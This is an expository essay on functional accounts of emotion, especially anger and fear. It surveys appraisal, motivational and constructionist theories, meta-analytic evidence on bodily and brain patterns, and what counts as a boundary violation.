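# Emotions as functional packages of behaviour: anger, fear and the emotions of non-human minds

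## What it means to define an emotion by what it does

A functional account identifies an emotion by its typical causes, its effects on behaviour and thought, and its purpose. How the emotion feels is a separate matter. Philosophers and psychologists have applied this approach to emotions of every kind, but anger and fear are the easiest to start with because the same event can produce either.

Suppose a stranger grabs your bag in the street. If he is slight, alone and off balance, you will probably be angry and pull back, shout, perhaps go after him. If he is holding a knife, you will probably be afraid, let go and step away. He grabs your bag in both cases, but your chance of stopping him is different. This illustrates the claim that when someone violates a creature's boundary, by intruding on something it treats as its own, the creature becomes angry if it expects to win by resisting and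 afraid if it expects to lose. The claim doesn't refer to sensations such as a hot face or a sinking stomach, so in principle it could be true of a dog with a bone, or of a robot, before anybody has settled what the dog or the robot feels.

### Emotion, feeling, mood, reflex and appraisal

Researchers use these words in conflicting ways. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) describes scientists who study the same state in the same animals but disagree about whether to call it an emotion. The definitions that suit a functional account come mostly from biology. An *emotion* is a short-lived central state that changes a creature's thinking, behaviour and physiology together in response to something relevant to its goals or well-being. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*. They include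 subjective experience among the things that change, but set it aside because it is so hard to measure.

A *feeling* is the conscious experience of an emotion. In this usage, being afraid differs from feeling afraid, even if the two usually occur together. The Transmitter cites an experiment in which people saw emotional faces too briefly to notice them, yet the faces changed how much of a pleasant drink they consumed. People who think emotions can be unconscious cite such results as evidence.

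A *mood* lasts longer than an emotion, is usually weaker, and has no particular trigger. You get angry when a driver cuts you off, but you can also be irritable without knowing why. Baciadonna and colleagues describe a mood as the cumulative effect of recent emotional episodes, so someone who has lost two bags this month may walk home wary of everybody. Moods could also have a use of their own. *Functional Perspectives on Emotion, Behavior, and Cognition* summarises a model by Trimmer and colleagues, who argue that a mood carries information about the benefits and drawbacks of preparing to act.

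A *reflex* is a fixed response to a stimulus. When the strap jerks, your fingers may tighten before you notice who is pulling, and they would tighten the same way whether it was a child or a man with a knife. The anger or fear that follows depends on how you judge the person, lasts longer than the tug, and can lead to many different actions. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler place emotions at a level of control between reflexes and deliberation. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), they imagine alien scientists who land on Earth with no concept of conscious experience. The aliens could explain a reflex by pairing a stimulus with a movement. To explain more complicated behaviour, they would have to infer internal states they could not observe directly, and Adolphs and Andler bet that one class of those states would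 roughly match what we call emotions. The psychologist Klaus Scherer expressed the same idea by calling emotions "decoupled reflexes". The stimulus is less tightly tied to the response, so a creature can still react quickly but has some choice about how.

The border between reflex and emotion is not sharp. A puff of air to the eye makes you blink, which is clearly a reflex. But when Kauvar and colleagues recorded brain activity in mice and neurosurgical patients, they found two phases after the puff. The first was a burst of sensory activity lasting about 200 milliseconds. About 700 milliseconds later came a slower state that spread across the brain, and its duration tracked how uncomfortable the patients said they were. According to the Transmitter, some researchers accept that slower state as an emotion, while others first want evidence that the creature has interpreted its situation.

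That interpretation is an *appraisal*, an evaluation of what a situation means for the creature in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* describes two people who lose their jobs, one of whom responds with anger and the other with joy. The psychologist Magda Arnold, who introduced the notion in 1960, thought that people appraise events by whether they are good or bad, whether they are present or absent, and how easy they are to attain or avoid. In Arnold's scheme, fear follows from something bad that has not happened yet but may, and would be hard to avoid. Richard Lazarus later listed six dimensions of appraisal, including *coping potential*, which is how far one can control, change or adjust to what is happening. An appraisal need not be put into words or reasoned out, as when a stranger pulls at the strap.

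### Two senses of function

"What an emotion does" can mean two things, and the heart is the standard example of the difference. A heart pumps blood, and a cardiologist can establish this by watching what happens to the rest of the body when the heart speeds up, slows or stops. Pumping is the heart's *causal role*, the part it plays now in the system around it. Pumping is also its *selected effect*, which is a claim about history, because hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. Hearts also make a thumping sound that doctors find useful, but the sound is not a selected effect, since it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

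An artificial heart takes over the causal role of the organ it replaces, pumping blood, but shares none of its history. It is for pumping because engineers designed it to pump, not because pumping helped any ancestor survive. A natural heart that has stopped no longer plays the causal role, yet a doctor calls it a *failed* heart because it is still for pumping.

Fear can be defined in the same two ways. In the causal-role sense, a creature is afraid if it is in a state that typically results from expecting defeat or harm and typically makes it seek safety. In the historical sense, it is afraid if it is in a state that exists because seeking safety kept its ancestors alive. The historical sense can explain mistaken fear by treating panic in an empty room as a malfunction, much like heart failure. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino uses the historical sense to explain such errors, and holds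 that fear represents danger because its function is to cause avoidance when danger is present.

Adolphs and Andler also rely on history. They borrow an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which two patches of damaged skin are physically identical, but the sun burned one and a chemical burned the other. Only the first is sunburn, and you can't tell which it is by examining the skin alone. They argue that emotions are states of the brain in the same way that sunburn is a state of the skin, and that identifying an emotion by its function generally requires knowing its "natural or engineered history". If a design history can establish a function as an evolutionary history can, as it does for the artificial heart, then we can't rule out emotions in a built thing from the start.

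These two senses also call for different evidence. Researchers can test a present causal role by experiment. Claims about selection are harder to check, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) remarks that evolutionary psychologists sometimes conclude that an emotion solved an ancestral problem merely because the story is plausible. One good outcome doesn't establish a function in either sense. The encyclopedia describes a customer who has lost his receipt, berates a blameless shop clerk and gets what he wants because the clerk is intimidated. It would be rash to infer from this case that the function of anger is to get refunds.

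### Feeling, evaluation and motivation

The modern debate over what emotions are usually starts with *What is an Emotion?*, an 1884 article by the American psychologist and philosopher William James. James argued that the sight of a bear directly sets off trembling and a pounding heart, and that fear is our feeling of those changes as they occur. This reverses the common-sense order, in which we meet a bear, are frightened, and run. His main argument is that if we imagine rage without the flushed face, the clenched teeth and the impulse to vigorous action, all that remains is a cold judgement that somebody deserves punishment.

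James is the leading figure in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the feeling tradition, which takes conscious experience as the essential part of an emotion. John Dewey objected in the 1890s that if we are angry because we strike, anger cannot be what makes us strike, and it is then hard to see why anger matters. Walter Cannon added in 1929 that the visceral changes in fear and anger are the same, so you could not tell which emotion you were in by perceiving them. Researchers still disagree about how far the bodily profiles of different emotions differ, so Cannon's point is weaker than it once looked. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, puts most weight on a third objection, that fear of a bear is about the bear, whereas a feeling of one's racing heart is about one's heart, if it is about anything.

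The evaluative tradition deals with that difficulty directly by treating emotions as judgements, which are plainly about things. For philosophers such as Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, to be angry at the thief is to judge that he has wronged you, and to be afraid of him is to judge that he is dangerous. But judgements seem too intellectually demanding and too dispassionate to be emotions. Someone can judge that a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon is safe and still be terrified of stepping onto it. Most researchers would also say that a mouse can be afraid, though few would credit it with the concept of danger. For these reasons, some philosophers have replaced judgements with something closer to perception. Psychologists in the tradition have mostly treated the evaluation as a cause of the emotion, which is the sense of "appraisal" that matters for the simple claim. Much of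 their evidence comes from asking people about their own emotions, however, and critics have long objected that the answers may reflect what people think would make anger appropriate rather than what caused it.

Dewey's own view founded the motivational tradition. He wrote that to call a man angry is chiefly to say that he "has assumed a readiness to act in certain ways". In 1986 the psychologist Nico Frijda developed this into the notion of *action readiness*, a state of being prepared and inclined to act towards some end, strong enough to interrupt whatever else one was doing. Scarantino's version goes furthest towards a functional definition. He argues that emotions are behavioural programs and that we should define them by how they change the likelihood of different actions. Fear makes every option that serves the goal of avoiding the threat more likely, whether that is running, hiding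 or handing over the bag, and anger does the same for options that serve attack. On his account, feelings may accompany this change but aren't necessary for it. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni, who work in the same tradition, disagree. They also define emotions by readiness for action, but they mean *felt* readiness, the experience of one's body preparing to retaliate or escape.

Some emotions do not seem to prepare people for any action, which is a problem for all motivational theories. Grief tends to reduce the inclination to act, and regret concerns a past that nobody can change. Different emotions can also share a tendency, since people avoid both what disgusts them and what frightens them. Tappolet concludes that distinguishing fear from disgust requires some representation of the object as dangerous or as contaminated, which reintroduces evaluation. Anger and fear are easier for these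 theories to distinguish because attack and escape are such different goals. Each goal can be pursued through different movements, so a frightened animal may fight if that is the way to safety.

Functional accounts are therefore closest to Scarantino's end of the motivational tradition, with appraisal supplying the input. Some are more ambitious than others. Adolphs and Andler defend only the general approach and decline to say what fear or anger in particular is for. They leave feelings out for methodological reasons, because verbal report is the only measure of feelings that researchers agree on, and a science that began with feelings would exclude infants, people with aphasia and every other species. They also argue that feeling doesn't distinguish emotions very well, since hunger and pain are also pleasant or unpleasant and also move us to act. They expect that feelings will eventually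 need explaining, but make no claim about how feelings and emotions are related. Leaving feeling out of a working definition doesn't show that an emotion can occur without it.

### Where the simple claim comes from

Thomas Hobbes came close to the simple claim in 1651. In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he defines fear as aversion together with the opinion that the object will hurt us. Courage is the same passion with the hope of avoiding that hurt by resistance, and anger is sudden courage. So for Hobbes, too, the prospects of resistance turn fear into anger. But his definition of anger doesn't require anyone to have violated a boundary. Any expected hurt is enough, and he brings in wrongdoing only for indignation, which is anger at a great and unjust hurt to somebody else. Aristotle's older definition centres on the violation, describing anger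 as a desire for revenge, accompanied by pain, over a real or imagined slight to oneself or to someone close.

The present-day version combines ideas from separate fields and shouldn't be credited to any one theorist. Evolutionary psychology contributes the idea that emotions are solutions to problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as fights and predators. The biology of animal contests adds the idea that a contestant should press on or withdraw according to its chance of winning. Appraisal theory supplies the psychological link, which the psychologist Ira Roseman has worked out most explicitly. In *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System* (2018), Roseman proposes that anger follows when another person causes an unwanted event and one's *control potential* is high, meaning that one can do something about it. Fear goes with low control potential.

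Roseman's scheme differs from the simple claim because it distinguishes fear from anger in two further ways. In fear, the outcome is still uncertain, and the cause is circumstance rather than a particular person. If another person remains the cause and only the control potential drops, the scheme predicts dislike, an inclination to keep one's distance, rather than fear. The knife in the example of the stolen bag obscures this because it both makes resistance hopeless and adds the danger of being stabbed. If the thief has no knife but runs very fast, you have almost no chance of getting the bag back, and you may well be furious without being at all afraid of him.

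## How an emotion differs from a list of behaviours

Anger and the behaviour typical of it can each occur without the other. If a thief escapes with your bag, you might be furious but walk home without anyone you pass being able to tell. An actor playing the scene might shout and clench his fists without being angry with anyone. The same behaviour can also come from different emotions. If the thief had backed you against a wall, you might have hit him because you were angry, or because you were terrified and he was blocking your escape, and someone who saw only the blow couldn't tell which.

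People often get angry without attacking anyone. Roseman cites a 1982 survey in which the psychologist James Averill asked residents and students about times they had been angry in the past week. Of those who answered, 93 per cent had felt like acting aggressively and 83 per cent said they had done so, but only 40 per cent had felt like using physical aggression. Three quarters reported non-aggressive responses, such as talking it over with the offender or with somebody neutral. If we defined anger as hitting, we would miss most of these episodes, and adding shouting to the definition would still leave out the calm conversations.

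### The behaviourist alternative

The behaviourists of the early and mid-twentieth century wanted to explain people without appealing to hidden mental causes. In 1919, John Watson treated emotional behaviour as a set of reflexes, some inborn and some learned, which doesn't explain how somebody can be angry and do nothing. B. F. Skinner and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a better answer. For Skinner, an angry man is one who has become more likely to strike or insult and less likely to help. He called emotions "excellent examples of the fictional causes" that people invoke to explain behaviour. Ryle compared many of our words for mental life to "brittle". A brittle glass would shatter if you hit it, but it can be brittle for years without breaking. In the same way, you can be angry all the way home without raising your voice, and an actor playing an angry man is not angry, because he has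 no inclination to hurt anyone once the curtain is down.

Defining anger as a disposition to behave in certain ways deals with the easy counterexamples, but it is hard to specify what the angry person would do. She would insult her boss, unless she wants a promotion, or thinks he would enjoy it, or believes a written complaint would hurt him more. Each added clause mentions something else she wants or believes, and behaviourists hoped to do without such inner states. The definition also leaves out what explains the disposition. A glass is brittle because of how its molecules are bonded, and a physicist who refused to look into those bonds would miss the explanation. Scarantino makes a similar complaint in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, that the behaviourists saw how closely emotions are tied to behaviour but failed to understand that emotions cause it.

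Functional accounts keep the tie to behaviour and put the cause back. They disagree about what kind of cause it is.

### Programs, readiness and strategies

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides think of the mind as a large collection of specialised programs for tasks such as finding food, falling asleep and recognising faces. Programs that are useful separately can interfere with each other. For example, falling asleep because you are tired is dangerous when something is stalking you. They argue that natural selection therefore also built programs that coordinate the others, and that these are the emotions. When you hear footsteps behind you on an empty road at night, your hearing sharpens, faint noises start to sound like people, hunger and tiredness fade, and you notice places to hide. On this account, fear is whatever sets off all these changes together. Anger also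 coordinates other programs, but for a different problem. As Roseman summarises their view, it makes you less willing to cooperate with someone and more willing to harm them, which gives them a reason to treat you better.

This idea is attractive because it explains why the changes occur together, including those that nobody else can see. It shares the weakness of all claims about selection, and Tooby and Cosmides need a separate claim about selection for each problem that our ancestors faced often enough for selection to act on it.

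For Frijda, the actions in an emotion belong together because they serve the same goal. He describes anger as a readiness to regain control or freedom of action, usually by removing an obstruction, and fear as a readiness to put oneself out of reach. Scarantino calls these goals relational goals. Many different actions can serve a relational goal, but not every action can. For example, someone afraid of an approaching tiger won't take a nap or walk up to it.

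Frijda holds that a readiness to act is an emotion only if it can interrupt other activities, a condition he calls *control precedence*. This excludes tendencies such as scratching your head when you think. Scarantino divides control precedence into two parts. An emotional tendency takes priority over everything else in attention and memory, and it prepares the body to act at the first opportunity. Both parts come in degrees. A charging tiger produces as much of each as a person can have, while a hostile audience produces less. Scarantino accepts that some weak cases will be neither clearly emotions nor clearly something else.

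He illustrates the point with two men called Matt, who are visiting a circus after hours when they find a tiger has escaped. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to get away, and run. Twin Matt is a soldier trained not to become afraid. He remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he stands still because he recalls a documentary that recommended it. Regular Matt works in a bank. He forgets the exit he has just walked through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger, and tramples the child. He has seen the documentary too, but he can't make himself stand still, so he climbs a small tree that the tiger can easily reach.

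Scarantino uses the story to argue against the theory that an emotion is a belief plus a desire, since the two men share both but not the emotion. The story also counts against defining fear as flight. The men do behave very differently if you watch them for more than a few seconds, as a behaviourist could point out, but trampling a child, seeing a tiger that isn't there and climbing a useless tree have nothing in common as behaviour. They belong together only because we would expect each of them from someone for whom getting away has taken priority over everything else.

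To explain restraint, Scarantino proposes a second, more general level of control that determines whether and how the tendency is expressed. If your boss insults you in a meeting, you may form a tendency to attack him and then notice that acting on it would hurt your career. You might let the tendency fade, though a careful observer could still see traces of it in your face. Or you might put it off and write a letter of complaint the next day. For Scarantino, the letter is an angry act only if you formed the plan while the tendency was active, the letter serves the same goal, and some of the tendency remains when you write. Someone who takes a beta blocker before giving a speech is not acting from fear, because she isn't afraid yet and the pill makes her calm rather than safe. A man running from a tiger doesn't want such a pill, which is a good reason to think that the goal of fear is safety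 rather than an end to the fear.

To account for grief, Scarantino says that grief and sadness have the goal of not engaging with the world at all, and that joy has the opposite goal. This keeps the theory uniform, but it stretches the word "goal" far beyond its ordinary sense, which is enough for anger and fear.

### Anger and fear in Roseman's scheme

Roseman's package has more parts. He treats each emotion as a strategy for coping with a type of situation. Natural selection has shaped the strategy, and people need not pursue it consciously. Its five components are thoughts and feelings, bodily changes, expression, readiness for particular actions, and what he calls *emotivational* goals, which the emotion itself supplies, as opposed to the goal whose frustration set it off. In one of his examples, a student who wants to give a seminar report is waiting for the partner who was supposed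 to present it with him. As the partner fails to appear, the student comes to want to make him keep his word.

| Component | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and feelings | Injustice; feeling hot and about to explode | Danger; feeling cold, with a pounding heart |
| Expression | Lowered brows, squarish mouth | Raised, straight brows, wide eyes, lips drawn back |
| Readiness to act | To yell, hit or criticise | To watch closely, and to hold still or flee |
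| Goal | To hurt the other person, get revenge or compel a change | To get to safety or prevent the harm |
| Strategy as a whole | Move against the other person | Move away from the threat, or stop moving towards it |

The chart these entries come from leaves out bodily changes, which Roseman describes in detail only for anger. In anger, adrenaline and noradrenaline rise, muscles tense, and blood vessels widen in the working muscles and the skin of the face while others constrict. He also mentions a proposed brain circuit that runs from the medial amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain.

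The components of anger make sense as parts of one strategy. Thoughts about the injustice keep attention on the offender and on ways of stopping him. The lowered brows and loud voice warn him of what may follow, so that he may give way before a fight starts, and the bodily changes supply the energy to fight if he doesn't. In fear, attention goes to the danger instead of the wrong, and the body prepares to leave or keep still. Fear succeeds if the frightened person escapes the danger, even if the other person doesn't give way.

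Roseman concludes that the specific function of anger is to coerce another person into acting differently, and that causing harm may be one means of doing so. People who recall being angry often say that they wanted to hurt someone, and Roseman includes this in his list. But in Averill's survey the target was a friend or loved one 54 per cent of the time, and when other researchers coded accounts of anger in marriage, they found an urge to hurt the partner physically in only 7 per cent of incidents and an impulse to take revenge in 2 per cent. A parent who is angry about an untidy bedroom mostly wants it tidied. This function also distinguishes anger from a motive such as hunger, which directs us to food, because anger can be used to change almost anything that another person does or fails to do.

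No single component is essential in this scheme. Roseman calls an emotion a syndrome, a set of features that tend to occur together, and gives several reasons why some may be missing. The anger may be weak, the person may be hiding it, or the presence of other people may make silence more effective than shouting. Emotions can also mix, as when a disobedient child runs into danger and the parent is frightened, angry and guilty within a few seconds. These explanations are sensible, but they make the theory hard to test. If we can explain away any missing component, we need another way to tell whether the package was there.

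### The state that the aliens infer

The aliens that Adolphs and Andler imagine need hidden states to explain anything more complicated than a reflex. Suppose they record ten things that seem to alarm an animal and ten things it does when alarmed. They could write a hundred separate rules linking each alarm to each response, or they could suppose that the animal has one internal state with ten causes and ten effects. Such an inferred state, called a *latent variable*, makes the account shorter. It also predicts that the responses should tend to strengthen and fade together, which the hundred rules don't.

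The aliens might divide up the emotions differently from us. Adolphs and Andler also doubt that the aliens would start with the brain. They point out that nobody could work out that a microprocessor was for playing computer games by measuring its circuits, and that it would be just as hard to work out what a state was for by looking only at neurons. The aliens would have to watch animals in their surroundings to learn what triggers the state and what it achieves.

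This is the most cautious of the four accounts. It requires that there be a pattern for the aliens to find, but not that emotions be programs from the Pleistocene, that they have a definite number of components, or that the point of anger be coercion.

### The constructionist objection

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist, thinks the pattern comes from the observer. Her view, constructionism, is that a brain assembles each instance of an emotion from general ingredients and learned concepts, and that neither anger nor fear has a fixed package.

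*The brain basis of emotion* (2012), by Lindquist, Wager, Barrett and colleagues, describes the ingredients of an emotion. The most basic is *core affect*, a representation of the state of the body that we sometimes experience as being more or less comfortable and more or less worked up. Another is conceptualisation, in which the brain uses past experience to make sense of what is happening now. Attention and words for emotions also play a part. A racing heart can become a sign of illness or an instance of anger or fear, depending on how the brain interprets it.

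In *What is An Emotion?*, a 2019 dialogue with Adolphs, Barrett argues that the brain has no direct access to the causes of the signals that reach it, so it has to guess at them from similar occasions in the past. If it draws on past escapes from danger, its guess takes the form of a plan for escaping, with the movements and bodily adjustments already under way. For Barrett, that plan is the fear, so fear is not a bodily reaction that we label afterwards. Children learn to make such plans partly through language. A parent says that a child is frightened when she cries, clings, hides or hits, and the child learns to group together behaviours that look nothing alike.

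Barrett argues that anger is not a fixed package because its instances vary in every respect that might define one. Angry people may shout, cry, smile, freeze or laugh, and each of these needs different support from the heart and lungs. Anger can also serve different purposes, such as removing an obstacle, winning a competition or negotiation, looking powerful, or protecting against a threat. Barrett thinks all of these count as anger because humans treat them as similar. She compares emotions to money. Shells and bits of paper become money because a group of people agree to give them a function, and a chemist could not find that function by analysing the paper. If emotions are like that, a functional definition of anger describes an agreement among humans, which the aliens would miss altogether.

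The argument from varied purposes is weaker than it looks. Winning a negotiation, looking powerful and driving off an attacker are all ways of getting another person to behave differently, so they fit Roseman's idea that anger coerces. But a sprinter running faster because she is angry doesn't fit it, and neither does someone kicking a jammed door. The claim about the body is easier to test.

### What the bodily and brain evidence found

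The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, blood vessels, sweat glands and other organs, largely without our intending it. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Levenson wrote, in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions*, that researchers now had enough evidence to assert that emotions differ in a limited set of autonomic responses. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested that idea on a much larger scale in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* If anger has a bodily fingerprint, episodes of anger may differ a little, as prints from one finger do, but they should be similar enough to distinguish from fear. Siegel and colleagues favour comparing anger to a species, whose members vary a great deal, with no individual as the standard.

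They searched for experiments published from 1950 to 2013 in which researchers induced an emotion in healthy adults in a laboratory and measured the change from a resting baseline. About 200 of the 644 studies they coded qualified, providing 739 effect sizes, including 286 for anger and 111 for fear. They ran a separate meta-analysis for each emotion, then used pattern classification to look for combinations of changes that might not show up in single measures.

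Across the emotions, 59.4 per cent of the bodily variables rose on average, but the pattern of changes didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results also varied between studies of the same emotion. For 54 per cent of the effects, chance differences between samples could not explain 30 per cent or more of the variation. The method used to induce the emotion, such as film or imagery, explained little of this unexplained part.

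This is strong evidence against a simple fingerprint, but it has some gaps on anger and fear. Heart rate supplied 244 of the effect sizes and skin temperature only 6, so the contrast between hot anger and cold fear was barely tested. Siegel and colleagues mostly relied on the original researchers' judgement of which emotion they had induced, and Levenson has argued that laboratory methods are often too weak to reveal the differences. An earlier meta-analysis of anger and fear in particular did find some consistency, along with a lot of variation. The team also acknowledge that few of the experiments varied the situation systematically, so the results show that bodies vary within an emotion, but not that they vary to suit what the person has to do.

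Later studies have had mixed results. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) reports on healthy older adults who watched short films meant to produce five emotions. The analysis could detect a bodily state at any point in the recordings, regardless of which film was playing, and the states still occurred more often during some films than others. However, everyone saw the films in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed.

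Even a successful classifier wouldn't prove that emotions have fingerprints. Siegel and colleagues compare the pattern it finds to the average American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014. That number could help distinguish American families from those of another country, but no family has 3.13 people. A computer may likewise separate anger from fear using an average pattern that no angry person shows. They also mention two experiments that used the same films and music. Both found patterns that distinguished the emotions, but the patterns in one did not match those in the other.

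Lindquist and colleagues tested whether each emotion has its own brain region. Popular proposals at the time linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex and anger to the orbitofrontal cortex. According to *The embodied brain*, the team pooled brain-imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes how they compared the activity associated with one emotion in each small area to the average for the other four emotions studied. They found that every region active in one emotion was also active in at least one other, and that many of these regions take part in memory, attention and other functions that aren't specific to emotion.

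That result refutes the idea that fear is located in the amygdala. It doesn't show that anger and fear lack separate circuits, because a scanner averages over many neurons and two circuits that pass through the same region would look like one. Nor does it rule out patterns spread across the whole brain, which *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* later looked for. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) compared eight predictions from the rival theories with brain scans of people experiencing emotions such as anger, sadness and happiness. It favoured construction, finding a shared neural basis and much that was specific to each person. In 2025, *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation* still started from the choice between dedicated regions and general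 networks. Stimulation is a promising way to investigate that question because it changes brain activity, whereas scanning only records it.

How much this evidence damages a functional account of emotion depends on the account. For now, the evidence is against the view that each emotion has its own heart rate or brain region. But Frijda and Scarantino identify an emotion by its goal, and fleeing and freezing place different demands on the heart even if both are attempts to stay alive. Roseman explicitly says that the body will vary with the action. These theories can accommodate the evidence, but they must also make predictions that could fail. The natural candidate is substitution. If you block a frightened animal's way out, it should try other things that would also make it safe, and it should stop once it is safe. If its behaviour in such tests showed no common aim, that would also count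 against the idea of a package held together by a goal.

### Can anyone check what an emotion is for?

In the 2019 dialogue, Adolphs and Barrett both reject everyday ideas about emotion as a foundation for science, and Barrett grants that an instance of anger is a functional state. They disagree about whether human inference only identifies that state or also helps to create it.

Adolphs says that he identifies an emotion by causes and effects that are public, so other scientists can look at the same animal and check. Barrett replies that if they all agree, they have shown that their judgements are reliable, but not that they are correct. When Adolphs gives the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood, Barrett answers that a lung specialist might say it delivers oxygen and a hormone specialist that it delivers hormones. She adds that a coffee maker can also prop up cookbooks.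 Adolphs accepts that a thing can have more than one function but denies that we are free to choose them. He argues that nobody designed the coffee maker to hold up books, and that evolution similarly determines which of fear's effects are its functions. Barrett thinks this assumes what he needs to prove, because a human being still has to infer what evolution selected for.

Her best example is an animal that stops moving in an unfamiliar cage. One scientist says that it is afraid, and another that it is saving energy. They may not be able to tell who is right from the stillness alone, but Adolphs's criteria give them more to test. If the animal is saving energy, its behaviour should depend a lot on how recently it has eaten and rather little on whether there is somewhere to hide. If it is afraid, it should take a hiding place when one is available. The scientists can vary feeding and shelter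 one at a time and see what happens, without relying on each other's intuitions about what fear looks like.

Barrett could accept the result of such an experiment and still refuse to call it fear. She allows that animals may share circuits for actions such as freezing, and objects only when somebody adds that the circuits are *for* protection and therefore emotional. Adolphs thinks this inference is no worse than the one astronomers make when they infer stars from what they see through telescopes. The two differ over whether fear exists independently of our concepts, as stars do, or depends on them, as money does. A state that makes an animal seek cover from threats seems more like a star, since it has that effect whatever anyone calls it. Barrett's worry has more force when the question is whether that state deserves the same name as a human being's fear of losing her job.

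### Several functions, and packages that develop

One can accept that emotions evolved and still think Adolphs's coffee maker is a bad model for them. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse complains that his colleagues treat organisms as if somebody had designed them, though hardly any of them believe it. A designer gives each part of a machine a job, whereas natural selection produces bodies in which most parts do several jobs and share them with other parts. Each emotion therefore adjusts the body, sends signals, and changes thinking and behaviour, and we shouldn't expect any one of these to be its real function. We also shouldn't expect sharp borders between emotions. Nesse compares them to blues, jazz and rock and roll, which grew out of one another and have clear central examples, although musicologists argue about the cases in between.

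Nesse thinks an emotion is unified by the kind of situation in which it gave our ancestors an advantage. The behaviours within one emotion can therefore vary in useful ways. People who become depressed after losing someone tend to cry and want company, while those who have failed at something tend to feel guilty, tired and pessimistic. Nesse and a colleague have suggested that this difference may be an adaptation, though he says the idea needs more work. If he is right, Roseman's claim that coercion is *the* specific function of anger is too simple, and so is any rule that assigns every intrusion to either anger or fear. We should expect clear cases of each, with unclear cases in between.

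Wood and Coan (2023), in *Beyond nature versus nurture*, suggest that a package of behaviour such as anger might develop in each person the way walking does, whereas both sides of the argument with Barrett tend to suppose that it must be either inherited or made up by a culture. In their view, no gene contains instructions for walking, but nearly everyone ends up with a similar gait because we have similar legs and similar ground to cover, and some ways of moving are much less tiring than others. On ice people take short, quick steps, and in deep sand they bend their knees more. Wood and Coan think that anger and fear are likewise solutions that people keep rediscovering because they meet the same problems with the same kind of body.

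On Wood and Coan's account, a newborn is either fussy or content. It can't run away, so a state that prepared it to run would be useless, and its best response to nearly every trouble is to get an adult to come. Later the child learns that the doctor's office means needles, and tries out ways to avoid going. She repeats what works, and each repetition makes it easier to fall into the same state next time. Wood and Coan call such a state an *attractor*, a term from the mathematics of changing systems for a state that a system tends to enter from nearby states and has difficulty leaving. This would explain why fear outlasts its cause, and why so many patterns in the brain and body can belong to one emotion, since a person can reach the same solution in many ways.

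They share Barrett's emphasis on learning, but they don't think a creature needs a concept of fear to be afraid, and they expect people everywhere to arrive at recognisably similar states. Their paper is a proposal and contains no new data, but they do make predictions, for instance that emotions which come on faster should take longer to fade. Their proposal also complicates the question of what an emotion is for. If fear takes shape because avoiding harm has benefited the creature during its own life, then its function comes partly from what that creature has learned and only indirectly from its ancestors' history.

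Because the details vary so much, Wood and Coan identify an emotion by its goal, as Scarantino does. One of their examples is a dog that snarls and lunges at strangers when on a lead but would keep its distance if free. The dog attacks because the lead prevents it from escaping. Unclipping the lead, somewhere safe, is a better way to find out whether such a dog is angry or afraid than studying its snarl.

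## What counts as a boundary violation

The simple claim is worth testing only if we can recognise a boundary violation without first checking whether anyone is angry. If we defined a boundary as whatever makes a creature angry when crossed, the claim would be true by definition. So we need other signs of what the creature treats as its own. For example, a dog carries a bone to a quiet corner, lies across it and watches the other dogs before any of them comes close. People leave a coat on a chair to keep the seat, and they expect others to ask before reading their letters.

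A boundary violation is an intrusion on something that a creature treats as its own to control or expects others to respect. Violations range from shoves to insults, for which the word "boundary" is less literal.

### From the body to social norms

The body is the most literal boundary, but contact alone doesn't violate it. You let a dentist drill into your tooth, but you would be furious if a stranger on a train stroked your cheek. The space around the body is similar. You put up with a stranger's elbow in a crowded lift, but you would object to it if the lift were otherwise empty.

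Physical restraint doesn't reliably produce anger either, at least early in life. Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026), in *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, point out that swaddling calms young babies. If an adult holds down the arms of a four- or five-month-old, the baby may struggle and look angry, but this is not usually its first reaction. Many babies look interested, perhaps because they take it for a game. Angry faces become more common once babies can move about on their own, when restraint is more likely to stop them doing something they want to do.

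A territory is a boundary that an animal can leave and still defend. According to *Volition and control in law and in brain science*, animals are often aggressive when they need to defend territory, mates, kin or resources from members of their own species. A rival can provoke this aggression before it touches or takes anything.

Possessions let us begin to separate the intrusion from the loss. In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) asked men in Shuar villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon to imagine coming home to find their chainsaw missing, and then seeing a visitor carrying it back, evidently used. The visitor had not asked to borrow it, but the owner had lost very little. The men's average answer was still 3.1 on a four-point scale on which 3 meant "angry". Women averaged 2.8 for a cooking pot borrowed without permission.

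People can get angry over their social standing, which involves no object, when an acquaintance forgets who they are or a partner never asks what they want. A place in a queue is partly a possession and partly a norm, since it is yours only because everybody accepts the rule. Norms that protect nobody in particular, such as the one against dropping litter, are furthest from possessions, and calling them boundaries is little more than a metaphor.

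Harm doesn't determine whether a boundary has been violated. The dentist hurts you without violating anything, and the visitor with the chainsaw did hardly any damage. Petersen, Sell and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice*, start from *exploitation*, which they define as imposing costs on somebody else for one's own benefit. This fits theft and queue-jumping well. But someone who opens a better bakery across the road from yours also imposes costs on you for his own benefit, and he hasn't crossed any boundary, because the customers were never yours to control.

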